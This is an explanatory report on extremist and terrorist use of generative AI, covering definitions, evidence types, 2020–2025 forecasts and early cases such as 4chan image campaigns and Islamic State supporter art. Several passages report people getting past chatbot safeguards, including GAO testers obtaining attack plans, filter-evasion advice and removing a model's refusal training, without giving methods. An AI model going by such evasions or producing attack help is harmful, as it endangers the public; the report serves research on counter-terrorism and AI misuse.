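# What extremist and terrorist groups have done with generative AI

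## Who is meant, and how anyone knows what they do

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. It reached a mass public in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and extremists began using the technology along with everyone else. Jihadist supporters and far-right networks have made propaganda with it. Members of armed groups, and some people planning attacks by themselves, have asked chatbots about weapons and targets. Researchers repeatedly ask whether these actors build their own models or use the same ones as the public, and whether the dangers that experts forecast have come about. The answers depend a good deal on who counts as a terrorist and what sort of evidence a researcher has.

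### Models, and whose computers they run on

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which consists of billions of numbers called weights or parameters. Developers adjust these numbers using a vast body of text until the model predicts well which words come next. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Developers train image and video generators in a similar way, using captioned pictures and clips. Because a model generates each answer anew, the same request can produce different replies, some of them wrong.

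A mainstream model is one that an AI company offers to the general public, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or the Chinese DeepSeek. People use it through a website or app, and it runs on the company's computers, so the company can keep a record of what they do and apply safeguards. The model may refuse a request, a filter may block the reply, staff may notice a pattern of misuse, and the company may close the account.

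The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* defines open-weight models as systems whose parameters anyone may freely download and adapt. When someone runs one on a private machine, the developer can't see how it is used and has no account to close. People can also retrain it, for instance to remove its refusals, which makes it a modified model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the risk of misuse after the open release of a dangerous model as persistent and irreversible. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the institute's estimate that, in hacking skills, the best open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months. The largest open models need far more computing power than a laptop has, which is a bigger obstacle for a fighter in the bush than for a student in Berlin.

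A bespoke model is a model or chatbot that an extremist actor has built or adapted for its own purposes. If a neo-Nazi downloads a model that a hobbyist has altered so that it no longer refuses requests, he is using a modified model. It becomes bespoke if he retrains it on an ideologue's writings.

DeepSeek falls into more than one of these categories because it runs a public chatbot and also publishes its models' weights. A witness who says that a group "used DeepSeek" probably means the chatbot on a phone, but the name alone does not establish whether a company could have monitored the group's use.

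### Four kinds of actor

Some terrorist organisations have a command structure. The best known is the Islamic State, whose branches include Islamic State Khorasan Province (ISKP), active in and around Afghanistan, and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), active around Lake Chad. ISWAP's rival there is JAS, and outsiders call both factions Boko Haram. Leaders of such organisations can issue orders, run official media, train members and forbid a tool, but the organisations are not necessarily good at technology. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes many terrorist groups as decentralised, divided and short of resources, with few elite engineers. It adds that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of attacks in the last decade, so a commander considering a complicated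 AI project has to weigh it against weapons that already work.

These organisations also have supporters, who live anywhere and mostly take no orders. They run supporter media, such as channels, posters, translations and videos that imitate official material without the organisation's direction. Followers of extremist groups regularly ask online how AI could help them plan attacks, according to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). These questions show what individual followers are curious about but are not evidence of an organisation's own plans.

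Loose far-right and nihilistic networks have no leaders or members in the ordinary sense. People drift through chat groups and forums, share memes and admire past killers. The label "nihilistic violent extremism" covers violence that isn't meant to advance a cause and comes from a "nothing matters" outlook, in the words of a Milwaukee Journal Sentinel article excerpted in the Counter Extremism Project's *Eye on Extremism* (2026). Incel communities, in which men blame women for their own lack of sexual relationships, are similarly loose.

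Finally, some individuals attack alone. Many have absorbed material from one of the networks above, and a supporter can become an attacker within weeks, so the categories overlap. Lone attackers differ in that nobody else decides on, pays for or checks their plans.

Researchers often sort these actors by ideology instead. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), which Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky wrote for VOX-Pol, an academic network on online extremism, compares Salafi-jihadists (who hold that a return to the earliest form of Islam requires armed struggle), the extreme right, incels and violent misogynists, and nihilistic or hybrid networks. Ideology explains a lot about content, but judging a threat requires knowing who chose the tool, whether the skill will outlast one person's involvement, and what traces the user leaves, all of which depend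 on how the users are organised.

Different kinds of extremists use AI-generated pictures for different purposes. In the jihadist material that Macdonald and Czerwinsky studied, AI images mostly avoided gore and human faces, which Salafi teaching does not permit, and favoured lions, horses and masked fighters in the style of older Islamic State propaganda. The extreme-right material included jokes, such as an image that put the man who in 2019 murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on a child's pink bicycle. Pictures of this sort typically carried the number of people the attacker had killed. A synthetic picture in an organisation's official media raises questions of authority and doctrine because it is published under the leadership's name, whereas a supporter who makes the same picture speaks only for himself. In a far-right network, the picture is meant to attract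 attention, and thousands of people on TikTok may engage with it without joining anything. Pictures hardly matter to someone preparing to kill alone. The important use in that case is private conversation with a chatbot, which nobody posts. A statistic that counted all four as "terrorists using AI" would be close to meaningless.

### Terrorism and violent extremism as contested terms

Neither terrorism nor extremism has a generally agreed definition. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024), a concept note for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, defines terrorism as the unlawful use or threat of violence, outside regular warfare and typically against civilians, in pursuit of political, ideological, religious or other objectives. It defines violent extremism as ideologies and actions that justify or promote violence for ideological, political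 or social goals.

Both definitions fit some of the actors above poorly. Boko Haram is an insurgency that fights armies as well as murdering villagers, so an assault on a Nigerian military base is hard to describe as "outside regular warfare". The nihilistic networks may have no objective at all, unless "other" is stretched to mean anything. Ewing and Speckhard (2026), in *Digital Malevolence*, argue that contemporary movements increasingly cross coherent political, religious and ideological boundaries, and propose looking at behaviour instead of belief.

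New Zealand's Christchurch Royal Commission of Inquiry, which examined the 2019 attack, found that most people who subscribe to an extremist ideology commit no violence. It reserved the term "violent extremism" for those who believe violence is a legitimate way to bring about change. Governments also keep lists of designated terrorist organisations, but Saltman and Gilmour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that many violent extremist groups are not on any of them. Both work at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body through which technology platforms cooperate against terrorist content, and they want research into how unstandardised definitions affect AI safety work. A company that bans only listed organisations will miss most of the far right, and a researcher who counts "extremist plots" will get a higher number than one who counts terrorism convictions.

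### Five kinds of evidence, and what each one misses

The oldest method is to collect what extremists post. Researchers follow channels and forums and save the material, as the British organisation Tech Against Terrorism did for its archive of AI-generated propaganda. This evidence is hard to dispute because anyone with access can inspect it. But an archive contains only what people chose to publish, so it misses private uses such as planning attacks. It also overrepresents uses that are easy to spot. A poster of soldiers with six fingers is recognisably AI-generated, while a speech translated by a chatbot may look like any other translation. If archives were the only source, extremists would appear to use AI almost entirely for propaganda. ADF Magazine, published by the US military's Africa Command, now says terrorist groups also use AI to plan attacks and teach bomb-making, which an archive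 of propaganda posters could not have shown.

AI companies have the conversations themselves, which the archives lack. Some publish reports on users they have banned, but they choose which cases to describe, when, and in how much detail. A company has reasons to show both that it catches bad actors and that there are few of them. Outside pressure has been weak. After the Christchurch attack, governments and technology companies signed the Christchurch Call, a pledge against extremist content online. Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) noted that signatories had virtually no reporting requirements. Google and Microsoft were the only companies in that year's progress report. In October 2026, Czerwinsky and Macdonald, in the second part of *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, were still urging developers to test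 their models against specific kinds of extremist and to publish what they find. Even a fully candid company could describe only the use of its own service, not what someone does with an open-weight model on a laptop.

Police and court records are the most direct evidence of AI use in preparing violence. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, analyses twelve violent plots, mainly in Europe and North America, in which the plotters had used chatbots. Records of such cases can include the questions a suspect typed, with dates, but they don't show that the answers helped. They also cover only people whom the authorities identified. They could make mainstream models look more dominant than they are, because mainstream chatbots leave logs that investigators can obtain, while a privately run model may leave much less. Early statements also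 need care. The paper opens with a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. About AI, the police had said only that he "is alleged to have used" it in potential planning.

Interviews with former members can show what happens inside an organisation, which none of the other sources do. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews that Juelich held with former Boko Haram members in summer 2025 and early 2026. Former members describe events from months or years before, and may confuse what they saw with what they heard from others. Many former fighters in north-eastern Nigeria also pass through a state programme that decides on their return to civilian life, so a man might play down his own part. He might also tell a foreign researcher the striking story he thinks she came for. HumAngle's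 *Seeking Redemption, Spurring Terror*, a Nigerian investigation carried out from November 2025 to May 2026, asked whether such men truly seek redemption or are only trying to survive. An interviewee's trust in the researcher reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Juelich has worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and says in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk about the subject is still hard.

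Evidence also comes from tests in which researchers take the role of terrorists. In spring 2026 investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the GAO published the results in November in *Artificial Intelligence*. All four chatbots produced plans that the investigators judged feasible, each in under twelve hours. The investigators triggered safeguards in all four but got past them. They said the information was not new, but that assembling it without the chatbots would have taken weeks or months.

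That is a serious finding about chatbots, but it is only indirect evidence about terrorists. The people typing were professional investigators who could tell a sound answer from a foolish one and who checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, skills and resources that a frightened nineteen-year-old would lack. A test of this design also does not measure uplift, meaning what a person can do with AI beyond what they could have done without it, for example with a search engine. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have the tool with people who don't. Saltman and Gilmour listed research comparing AI-assisted extremist activity with the same activity by other means among the work still to do.

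Test results also change as people repeat them. In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models, and the German broadcaster DW reports that 32 percent of the requests yielded usable information. Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova write of the same test that a third of the *models* gave helpful responses. That would mean only about nine models did so, whereas under DW's version most of the 27 could have. DW's version is more specific and probably right, so a reader who saw only the other would be misled about which companies to worry about.

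### Documented, claimed and possible use

Statements about extremists and AI can be sorted into three kinds by the evidence behind them. A use is documented when there is a trace that someone other than the speaker can check, such as a video that researchers have saved or a chat log that prosecutors have submitted in court. It is claimed when a person or institution in a position to know says it happened, and outsiders have to take their word for it. The Montreal police statement is a claim in this sense, and so is everything in the Boko Haram interviews, however many former members agree. A company's account of a banned user is close to documentation if the company publishes the exchanges, but it is a claim if the company publishes only its conclusion. A use is possible when a test or forecast shows that a model would answer or that a group could benefit, whether or not anyone has tried.

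A use labelled "claimed" may still be true. Several former fighters who independently describe the same training course may be better evidence than one ambiguous log. The label helps keep track of what would have to be true for the statement to be wrong. A documented use can be trivial, such as a supporter's picture of a lion, which is as well documented as anything in this field.

Writers on the subject, even careful ones, often mix these categories. Saltman and Gilmour set out to map documented cases separately from experts' concerns. But in their list of current concerns, one example of AI in recruitment is a jailbreak in which researchers got a chatbot to point them to an al-Qaeda website, which shows only a possible use. An example for attack planning is the Somali jihadist group al-Shabaab flying drones for reconnaissance, which is documented but, as they describe it, involves no AI.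 Cook and her co-authors are clearer. They divide the research up to October 2024 into theoretical work that anticipates how terrorists might exploit AI and newer experiments that test the tools in controlled conditions, and they note that the experiments also serve to anticipate. On that description, much of what experts had written about terrorists and generative AI by late 2024 concerned possible use.

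## What was predicted, 2020 to 2025

Experts made detailed predictions about extremists and language models two years before ChatGPT's public release. The forecasts often sound alike, but the evidence behind them ranges from a set of experiments to a vote.

### Before ChatGPT

In 2020 OpenAI let selected users try GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text they typed. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, an American graduate school, tested what a far-right propagandist could do with it. They compared it with its predecessor, GPT-2, which their centre had trained for 10 to 12 hours on a large collection of manifestos by white supremacist mass shooters. After that training, everything GPT-2 produced sounded like a manifesto. GPT-3 could imitate the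 manifestos after seeing only a few examples, typed in ahead of the request.

Their clearest experiment concerned QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which Donald Trump is fighting a secret cabal of satanic elites. When the researchers asked plain questions, GPT-3 gave neutral answers, for instance that there was no evidence that "Q" was a military intelligence official. They then asked the same questions again, preceded by three sample questions with answers a believer might give. This time GPT-3 answered that Q was an insider, and its replies to further questions included the claim that vaccines were meant to sterilise people. In other tests it produced antisemitic comments in Russian and whole threads in the style of Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum, with several invented users agreeing with one another. To avoid cherry-picking, the researchers printed only results from their first or second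 attempt.

McGuffie and Newhouse inferred that extremists could fill forums with synthetic conversation, making a movement look bigger than it was and surrounding newcomers with agreement. This went beyond their experiments, which showed only that the model could write the text and that two specialists found it believable. Nobody measured whether it fooled or persuaded anyone else. McGuffie and Newhouse recommended a survey to find out, and they thought that extremists' habitual distrust might make machine-written material less effective.

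They worried mainly about who would control such models. They considered OpenAI's own precautions strong, but thought people would likely succeed in misusing unregulated copies with little experimentation. Open-weight models later gave people roughly that kind of unregulated access.

A year later, *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), by the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) and the United Nations Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT), covered AI of every kind. Staff read articles, official reports and news stories, and held one online meeting of experts in February 2021. They asked the 27 participants how likely it was that terrorists would use AI maliciously. About twelve (44 percent) answered "very likely", the rest "somewhat likely", and nobody "unlikely". The published result gives no deadline and no minimum for what would count as malicious use, so it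 is difficult to see what could have proved the group wrong.

The participants reasoned that AI was becoming cheap and easy enough for people without much expertise to use, that it would let attackers act on a larger scale, and that society increasingly depended on data and networks that attackers could disrupt. They also thought terrorists had an advantage over police forces, because even a failed attack frightens people and terrorists do not have to worry about civil liberties.

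UNICRI and UNCCT set out sixteen possible uses. Six would strengthen cyberattacks or secret communication, for example by guessing passwords. Others included driverless cars used as weapons, drones with facial recognition, biological weapons aimed at particular genetic groups, faked voices for fraud, deepfakes for propaganda and doctored passports. None of the sixteen headings was about a would-be attacker questioning a chatbot.

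The paper found "no clear evidence of the actual use of AI by terrorist organizations". It had only related cases, such as a 2016 Islamic State video of a remote-controlled car with mannequins inside, a supporter's 2020 video explaining facial recognition, and many ordinary drones flown by hand. It argued by analogy that terrorists had adopted earlier technologies and that it was prudent to assume they knew about AI, so the question was "whether – or perhaps better 'when'" they would use it.

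### After ChatGPT

By early 2024, forecasters could examine widely available AI products and a few real examples of extremists trying them. *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?* (Wells, 2024), written for the Middle East Institute in Washington, is the most sceptical of the main forecasts. David Wells had worked on counter-terrorism for the British intelligence agency GCHQ and later headed research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate. For each possible use of AI, he asked whether it would improve something terrorists could already do or give them a new ability.

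He put propaganda firmly in the first category. Extremist groups had relied on a few people for translations, which were often poor, while AI could produce text, sound and pictures in many languages almost instantly. Supporters with little skill might soon be "flooding the zone" with material of uneven quality. He also expected AI to make the shared database that large platforms use to recognise known terrorist files by their digital fingerprints less effective, because altered versions that no longer match would be easy to produce.

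Wells was much less convinced that AI would help with attack planning. A chatbot could in theory summarise public information about a target, but the models of the time often made things up, and a plotter who trusted an invented fact could ruin his own plan. Wells thought that relying on AI for information was about as likely to hinder terrorists as to help them. On biological weapons, he cited a 2023 RAND Corporation study, which found that several models gave guidance that could assist in planning an attack but no explicit instructions for making a weapon. His argument about planning rested largely on the models' unreliability, so it would weaken as they improved.

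Wells also considered a "terrorist GPT", a custom chatbot that would radicalise and recruit. He knew that researchers with a budget of under $200 had undone the safety training of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. But removing a model's refusals is much easier than building a chatbot that matches a skilled human recruiter, which he thought took more expertise, hardware and time than most terrorists had. A group would also have to trust that nobody else could read what its recruits typed. He thought it more likely that a crude chatbot would push an already vulnerable person towards violence.

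He argued that AI might supply the technical skill groups lack for cyberattacks, but that those seeking publicity would still have more reason to use bombs. Hackers attack so many targets every day that one more attack makes little spectacle, and a group may struggle to prove that it was responsible, whereas a bombing attracts attention and is easier to claim credibly.

These judgements rest on a view of how terrorists choose tools. Wells expected them to weigh a technology's cost, complexity and fit with their methods and beliefs, as well as what it could do. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, describes a similar theory by the scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, that violent extremists tend to adopt things that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and sold off the shelf. A chatbot on a phone fits that description fairly well, but training a model does not. Wells also expected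 supporters to experiment with little direction from leaders. He suspected that AI's main effect on terrorism would be indirect, through lost jobs and a public that could no longer tell what was true.

A month later Baele and Brace (2024), in *AI Extremism*, a report for VOX-Pol, took a wider view and expressed fewer doubts. They wrote that AI would "sooner or later percolate" into extremism and terrorism, and that it already had. They covered generative models, systems that recognise patterns, such as faces, and systems that make decisions, such as those in autonomous weapons. For each type they described what it would allow an extremist to do. They did not expect every kind of extremist to take up every opportunity, and they noted that the technology would also create dilemmas for extremist groups.

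McGuffie and Newhouse had not measured how audiences reacted, but Baele and Brace could also draw on experiments that did. In one, people accepted fake news written by a language model when it suited their politics. In another, a deepfake of a politician sharing a joke that insulted Jesus had negative effects on viewers. This is better evidence that synthetic material can influence people, though it concerns political audiences in general, and believing a false story is very different from joining an armed group.

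By this time there was enough writing on the subject for a systematic review, which searches the literature by fixed rules and summarises whatever meets its criteria. *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and Terrorism* draws on 28 sources found through five databases and Google Scholar. The reviewers had no doubt that terrorist organisations would try to use AI, and concluded that it would probably strengthen their propaganda and recruitment, cyber operations, and attack tactics and strategies, and help with various everyday tasks.

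Twenty-eight sources is a small number for such a broad subject, and they aren't all independent if many of them drew on one another, as the forecasts above did. UNICRI and UNCCT took their starting categories from a well-known 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, and Wells cited earlier work by both Baele and Brace. A review like this can establish what experts expect, but it can't contain better information about terrorists than the studies it collects.

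### Hall's seven categories

The barrister Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, reports to Parliament on how the terrorism laws work. He devoted an annex of his July 2025 report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, to generative AI. Hall (2025) drew on existing research, workshops, and his own conversations with chatbots that people had set up to imitate terrorists. He wanted to know whether the law would cover the harm AI might do, and divided that harm into seven categories.

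He called the first "propaganda productivity", meaning the same posters and magazines as before, made faster and by fewer people and translated at little cost. "Propaganda innovation" meant new kinds of material, such as racist games that count kills, or deepfakes in which dead leaders and notorious killers speak to viewers. He doubted that every group would want these. An organisation like al-Qaeda, which values authentic messages from senior leaders, might avoid them, while the extreme right could enjoy a boom. Large quantities of machine-made propaganda might also put people off.

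Hall worried most about "chatbot radicalisation", in which a lonely person already looking for extreme answers could end up in a closed loop with a patient, friendly and always available chatbot. He added that the user largely determines what a chatbot says, since even one posing as Osama bin Laden will provide a cake recipe if asked. He knew of only one case anywhere in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack plan, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow intending to kill the Queen.

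Two categories concern violence directly. "Attack facilitation" covers help with targets, weapons and avoiding detection. Hall was unsure how much AI would help, and expected gains to be gradual and to matter most to people acting alone. He expected safeguards and false answers to limit its usefulness, and thought caution might keep terrorists off online services until models that run offline were readily available. "Attack innovation" covers methods that would otherwise be out of reach, chiefly biological or chemical agents and cyberattacks. Hall noted that making such agents with AI would still require prior expertise.

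The last two are "moderation evasion", in which propagandists disguise known material or produce so much that platforms can't keep up, and "social degradation", in which disinformation makes a society angrier and more divided until some of its members turn violent. Hall considered evasion a present danger, although he thought laziness might hold propagandists back. Terrorism law does not cover slow social degradation. He left some topics out of his study, including AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves and the use of AI in fraud or money laundering to finance terrorism.

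Hall also described an argument that others might "plausibly" make against new laws. They would say that terrorists will exploit generative AI just as they exploit vans, and that the absence of AI-enabled attacks could suggest "the whole issue is overblown". But his own summary was that terrorists "will" exploit the technology. As a reason not to wait, he pointed out that the internet changed terrorism many years before Parliament passed a law on online safety. He wanted the government to consider a new offence based on race hatred, and preferred any further change to target AI tools of particular risk.

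### Did the forecasts create the threat they described?

Some scholars of security politics have made a harsher criticism of the UN's 2021 report and a companion volume on using AI against terrorism. They argue that the UN created an image of AI-enabled terrorism before there was evidence of any. On their reading, the lack of evidence became a reason for more vigilance, and real incidents with drones and remote-controlled cars made imagined ones with AI seem more credible. The UN's experts also scored three fictional scenarios for likelihood on a scale up to five, which made speculation look like measurement. The scores ranged from 2.8 for a drone swarm that kills an activist to 3.8 for a bombing made possible by forged passports. The critics worry that once a future threat appears certain, governments can present AI surveillance as a technical necessity and avoid a political debate about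 it.

The criticism is convincing about the numbers, which are the opinions of a small invited group and contain no information about terrorists. It does not make the forecast false, since forecasts come before the evidence. The UN bodies said they had found no evidence and labelled their scenarios as fiction, but later accounts did not always include these caveats. In June 2025, *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'* (Koithara, 2025) presented *Algorithms and Terrorism* as a new report from May of that year. The UN's own copy has a 2021 copyright, and "very likely" was the minority answer in its survey. Unless the UN had issued a revised edition, the article was reporting a four-year-old opinion, from before ChatGPT, as news.

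More recent forecasters have separated the two. In its 2026 study, CSIS expects extremists to exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, and it expects the result to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

### Eight predictions

The forecasts of 2020 to 2025 contain eight predictions specific enough to check against events. All eight are about what extremists do, so researchers' tests of chatbots cannot confirm them.

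1. A flood of propaganda: extremists will use AI to publish far more material, in more languages, than they did before. Checking this requires a count of all their output, because AI-made posters may only replace posters that somebody used to make by hand.

2. Persuasive deepfakes: extremists will circulate fabricated video or audio of real people, and a significant audience will believe it or act on it. The existence of such a clip is not enough.

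3. Recruitment by chatbot: conversations with chatbots will bring people into extremist movements. A supporting case would be one in which the chatbot did a substantial part of the persuading, as opposed to one in which a committed extremist also happened to use it.

4. Groups building their own models: an extremist organisation or network will build or adapt a model and put it to regular use. McGuffie and Newhouse feared that uncontrolled copies would make this kind of thing easy, whereas Wells thought a capable recruiting chatbot was beyond most terrorists.

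5. Help with attack planning and conventional weapons: people preparing attacks with guns, knives, vehicles or explosives will get uplift from AI, and not merely use it.

6. Help with chemical or biological weapons: AI will bring an extremist materially closer to making or using one.

7. Cyberattacks: terrorists will use AI to carry out attacks on computer systems that do serious damage, which is more than defacing a website.

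8. Fundraising: terrorist groups will use AI to raise significant sums, for example through fraud with faked voices, ransomware or cryptocurrency trading. UNICRI and UNCCT described all three possibilities in 2021.

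## First experiments, 2023 to early 2024

Tech Against Terrorism alerts technology platforms to terrorist material so that they can remove it. *Disrupting Terrorism Online in 2023*, a year-end review by its director, Hadley (2023), reports that its analysts had watched extremist channels for years but began to track generative AI only in 2023. By that November they had saved more than 5,000 AI-generated items, the main figure in the organisation's *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI*. This was the first sizeable body of evidence for checking the forecasts.

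The analysts found the items in places where violent Islamists and neo-Nazis share material. This test would include a picture that a neo-Nazi copied from a meme site as well as one he made for his own channel. The analysts also had to judge whether a picture was AI-generated, and in one of its own examples the organisation said only that this was "highly likely".

### What share of extremist material was it?

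Tech Against Terrorism described the 5,000 items as "a fraction of this kind of material available on the internet". It gave no total for extremist propaganda, so nobody can work out what share was AI-generated. The prediction of a flood depends on that share.

The nearest published total is Tech Against Terrorism's log of 18,995 web addresses containing terrorist content in the year to 30 November 2022. It cannot be used to calculate what share of terrorist content was AI-generated, because it covers the year before ChatGPT's release and counts addresses, each of which may lead to a single picture or a whole library. The log also did not yet include unofficial supporter media, where much of the AI-generated material appeared.

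Tech Against Terrorism saw "tentative experimentation" with the tools among extremists, which probably pointed to heavier use later. In its explainer *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*, it judged that extremists mainly used AI to speed up work that people were already doing. A few months later, Wells wrote that it was unsurprising to see so few signs of exploitation, since the tools had only recently become widely available.

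### Four cases

Tech Against Terrorism singled out four cases, and in none of them did an organisation's leaders or official media use the AI.

In one early case, a channel on a popular messaging app shared racist, antisemitic and pro-Nazi images, allegedly made with an unnamed but legitimate app from Google's Play Store. In another, a propaganda outlet that supported al-Qaeda based its posters on images that were probably AI-generated, though the tool is unknown. In a third, a group offering technical support to Islamic State followers published a guide to using ChatGPT without being identified.

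The remaining case is the most interesting, although the only evidence for it is one person's claim. An Islamic State supporter claimed to have used an open-source tool to transcribe and translate a message from the group's leadership that its official media had published. Wells thought AI would make this kind of translation easier, and an open-source tool lets supporters do it without any company seeing.

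Tech Against Terrorism worried most that altered files would escape fingerprint matching, a fear Wells shared. For instance, AI might turn one video into thousands of variants. None of the four cases shows anyone doing this, so it was still only a possible use.

### Image-making on the far right

The far right moved faster. On 3 October 2023 Microsoft made OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, available to all users of its search engine, Bing. Within two days journalists were reporting that users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, had organised a campaign around it. 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* describes a thread that invited people to make propaganda "for fun" and linked to an illustrated guide. Users were to generate a picture, add a caption that made it look like part of a political campaign, and post it on Telegram, Twitter or Instagram.

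The following month Media Matters, an American group that monitors right-wing media, found hundreds of cases of 4chan users sharing a link to Bing's generator. The threads had drawn more than 100,000 replies, many with a picture that looked AI-generated. The reply count is a better measure of enthusiasm than of how many images users made, because not every reply included a picture and the same people return to such threads day after day. Both companies prohibited hateful content, and the safeguards had some effect, since the threads warned that certain words would get a user temporarily locked out. The threads also linked to advice on avoiding the filters. Microsoft said it was investigating, and in November it announced a partnership with Tech Against Terrorism to counter AI-generated extremist content.

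The campaign lasted, and Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner (2024) counted at least 500 appearances of one image-making tutorial on 4chan in *From Memes to Mainstream*, a study for the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism in Israel. Users pasted the same block of text into many threads, so fewer than 500 people may have posted it. The tutorial included an instruction to take the pictures "beyond the site", and users explained how in other posts from the winter of 2023–24. They discussed setting up fake accounts on X and TikTok, giving each a persona that would appeal to a particular audience, and using the accounts to boost one another's posts. They hoped to exploit anger at Israel during the war in Gaza to win over people who would never visit a neo-Nazi forum.

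Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner believe the strategy worked. Using four case studies, including one of images about a tunnel discovered at a Brooklyn synagogue, they conclude that the campaign exposed at least tens of millions of people to antisemitic stereotypes. Exposure is a weak measure because it counts someone who scrolls past an image the same as someone who believes it. But the figure suggests that images made on a fringe board could spread well beyond it. They spread through mainstream platforms, and many were made with a mainstream model.

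It is doubtful whether any of this is terrorist use, because nobody gave the 4chan users orders and many of them were there for amusement. *Weapons of Mass Hate Dissemination* (Borgonovo, 2024) covers people much closer to violence. Borgonovo and two colleagues from an Italian research group wrote it for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), an academic network. They followed a loose collective of neo-Nazi Telegram channels, most of which distribute instructions for racist attacks. The collective is accelerationist, meaning that its members want violence to hasten the collapse of society.

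The researchers used digital ethnography, which involves spending time in an online community and interpreting what happens there, a method suited to questions about meaning. They sorted the AI-generated pictures into three types: glorified Nazi soldiers and masked fighters, racist and antisemitic scenes, and memes built on familiar far-right characters such as Pepe the Frog. They did not draw a formal sample or count the pictures of each type. Two channels devoted to AI imagery had together posted nearly 8,000 photos, more than the whole archive Tech Against Terrorism had announced three months earlier, though not every photo was necessarily synthetic. Because the researchers picked these channels for their AI content, this number is not evidence of how common such pictures were in the rest of the collective.

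Borgonovo also found members using chatbots. One channel posted a chatbot's answers to a user's questions about explosives. Another explained how to run a model without its restrictions and used AI to summarise an accelerationist manifesto, making it easier to share. These are early documented cases of extremists asking chatbots such questions. But a person who publishes the answers to his followers is probably showing off, and the study contains no evidence that anyone acted on them.

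### Pictures by Islamic State supporters

Earlier the same month GNET published *AI Caliphate*, for which Criezis (2024) collected 286 AI-assisted images that pro-Islamic State accounts had made or shared. She searched Instagram for public accounts that supported the group and noticed the same cartoons of masked fighters on one profile after another. By checking which accounts these users followed, she traced the cartoons to a single person, who also posted on Pinterest, the art-sharing site Pixiv, and a platform she calls Meta.

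That one supporter produced 215 of the images, or 75 percent. Of the rest, 28 came from an account that raised money for people in the camps of eastern Syria. It had not made them, and they did not explicitly support the Islamic State. Another account supplied nine, only one of which was explicitly supportive. Without the main supporter, fewer than forty openly pro-Islamic State images remain. Criezis acknowledges the imbalance and rightly treats it as a finding, since it shows how much one dedicated person could make by early 2024. The study is poor evidence, though, that many people were doing this.

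She labelled each picture by its style and contents. Cartoon and anime styles were the most popular. The group's flag appeared in 45 percent of the posts and weapons in 121 images. Criezis also reports that executions and terrorist attacks made up 77 percent of the data set, which is hard to reconcile with her other figures. She puts executions alone at 44 percent, which would be about 126 images, more than the 121 with weapons. Yet her three most frequent labels include weapons but not executions. The 77 percent probably describes only the violent images.

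Criezis does not name any particular AI tool. The main supporter combined generated images with hand drawing and photo editing, which Criezis thought offered far more than AI alone. On about 22 percent of the images, someone had blurred the flag or covered it with a sticker, apparently to get past moderators. The main supporter did this widely on Instagram and Meta but left clear versions on Pinterest and Pixiv.

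Many followers praised the pictures, but some found them repetitive and others called the style un-Islamic. The makers replied that AI art was permissible as long as it showed no faces. Most of the main supporter's later images contained only the flag, although Criezis does not claim to know whether the criticism caused the change. Hall later doubted that every group would welcome new kinds of AI propaganda. In this case, followers objected publicly without any leader involved.

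### Cloned voices and a Hamas taunt

A third GNET study, *AI Jihad* (Siegel, 2024), presents two cases without a counted sample. In the first, the spokesman for Hamas's military wing claimed on television in December 2023 that Israeli soldiers wear nappies. AI-generated pictures of soldiers in nappies and fake recordings of Israeli commanders then circulated widely on TikTok, YouTube and Twitter. Siegel calls this a strategic use of AI by Hamas. His evidence shows that the joke came from Hamas but not who made the pictures, and a taunt like this can spread without an organisation behind it.

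In the second case, sympathisers of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State cloned the voices of cartoon characters and YouTube stars and had them sing battle nasheeds, unaccompanied religious songs that jihadists use to rouse fighters. Some of the clips drew hundreds of thousands of views on TikTok. Siegel thinks the makers were aiming at children and teenagers, which is plausible given that SpongeBob was one of the voices.

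Siegel argues that material like the recording of SpongeBob singing for jihad succeeds because it is funny and easy to share, even though it is obviously fake, and that labelling it as AI-generated would therefore do little. Forecasters had worried about deepfakes that fool people, but the early successes were jokes. The first synthetic news bulletins came later in 2024.

### From 5,000 items to 20,000

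In 2024 Tech Against Terrorism reported that its archive held more than 20,000 items of AI-generated content. The number appears in *OpenAI Report Highlights Need to Tackle Disinformation Actors*, its response to OpenAI's first report on the misuse of OpenAI products. The response doesn't break the number down by ideology, medium or date, and the number isn't enough to show that extremist use quadrupled within months.

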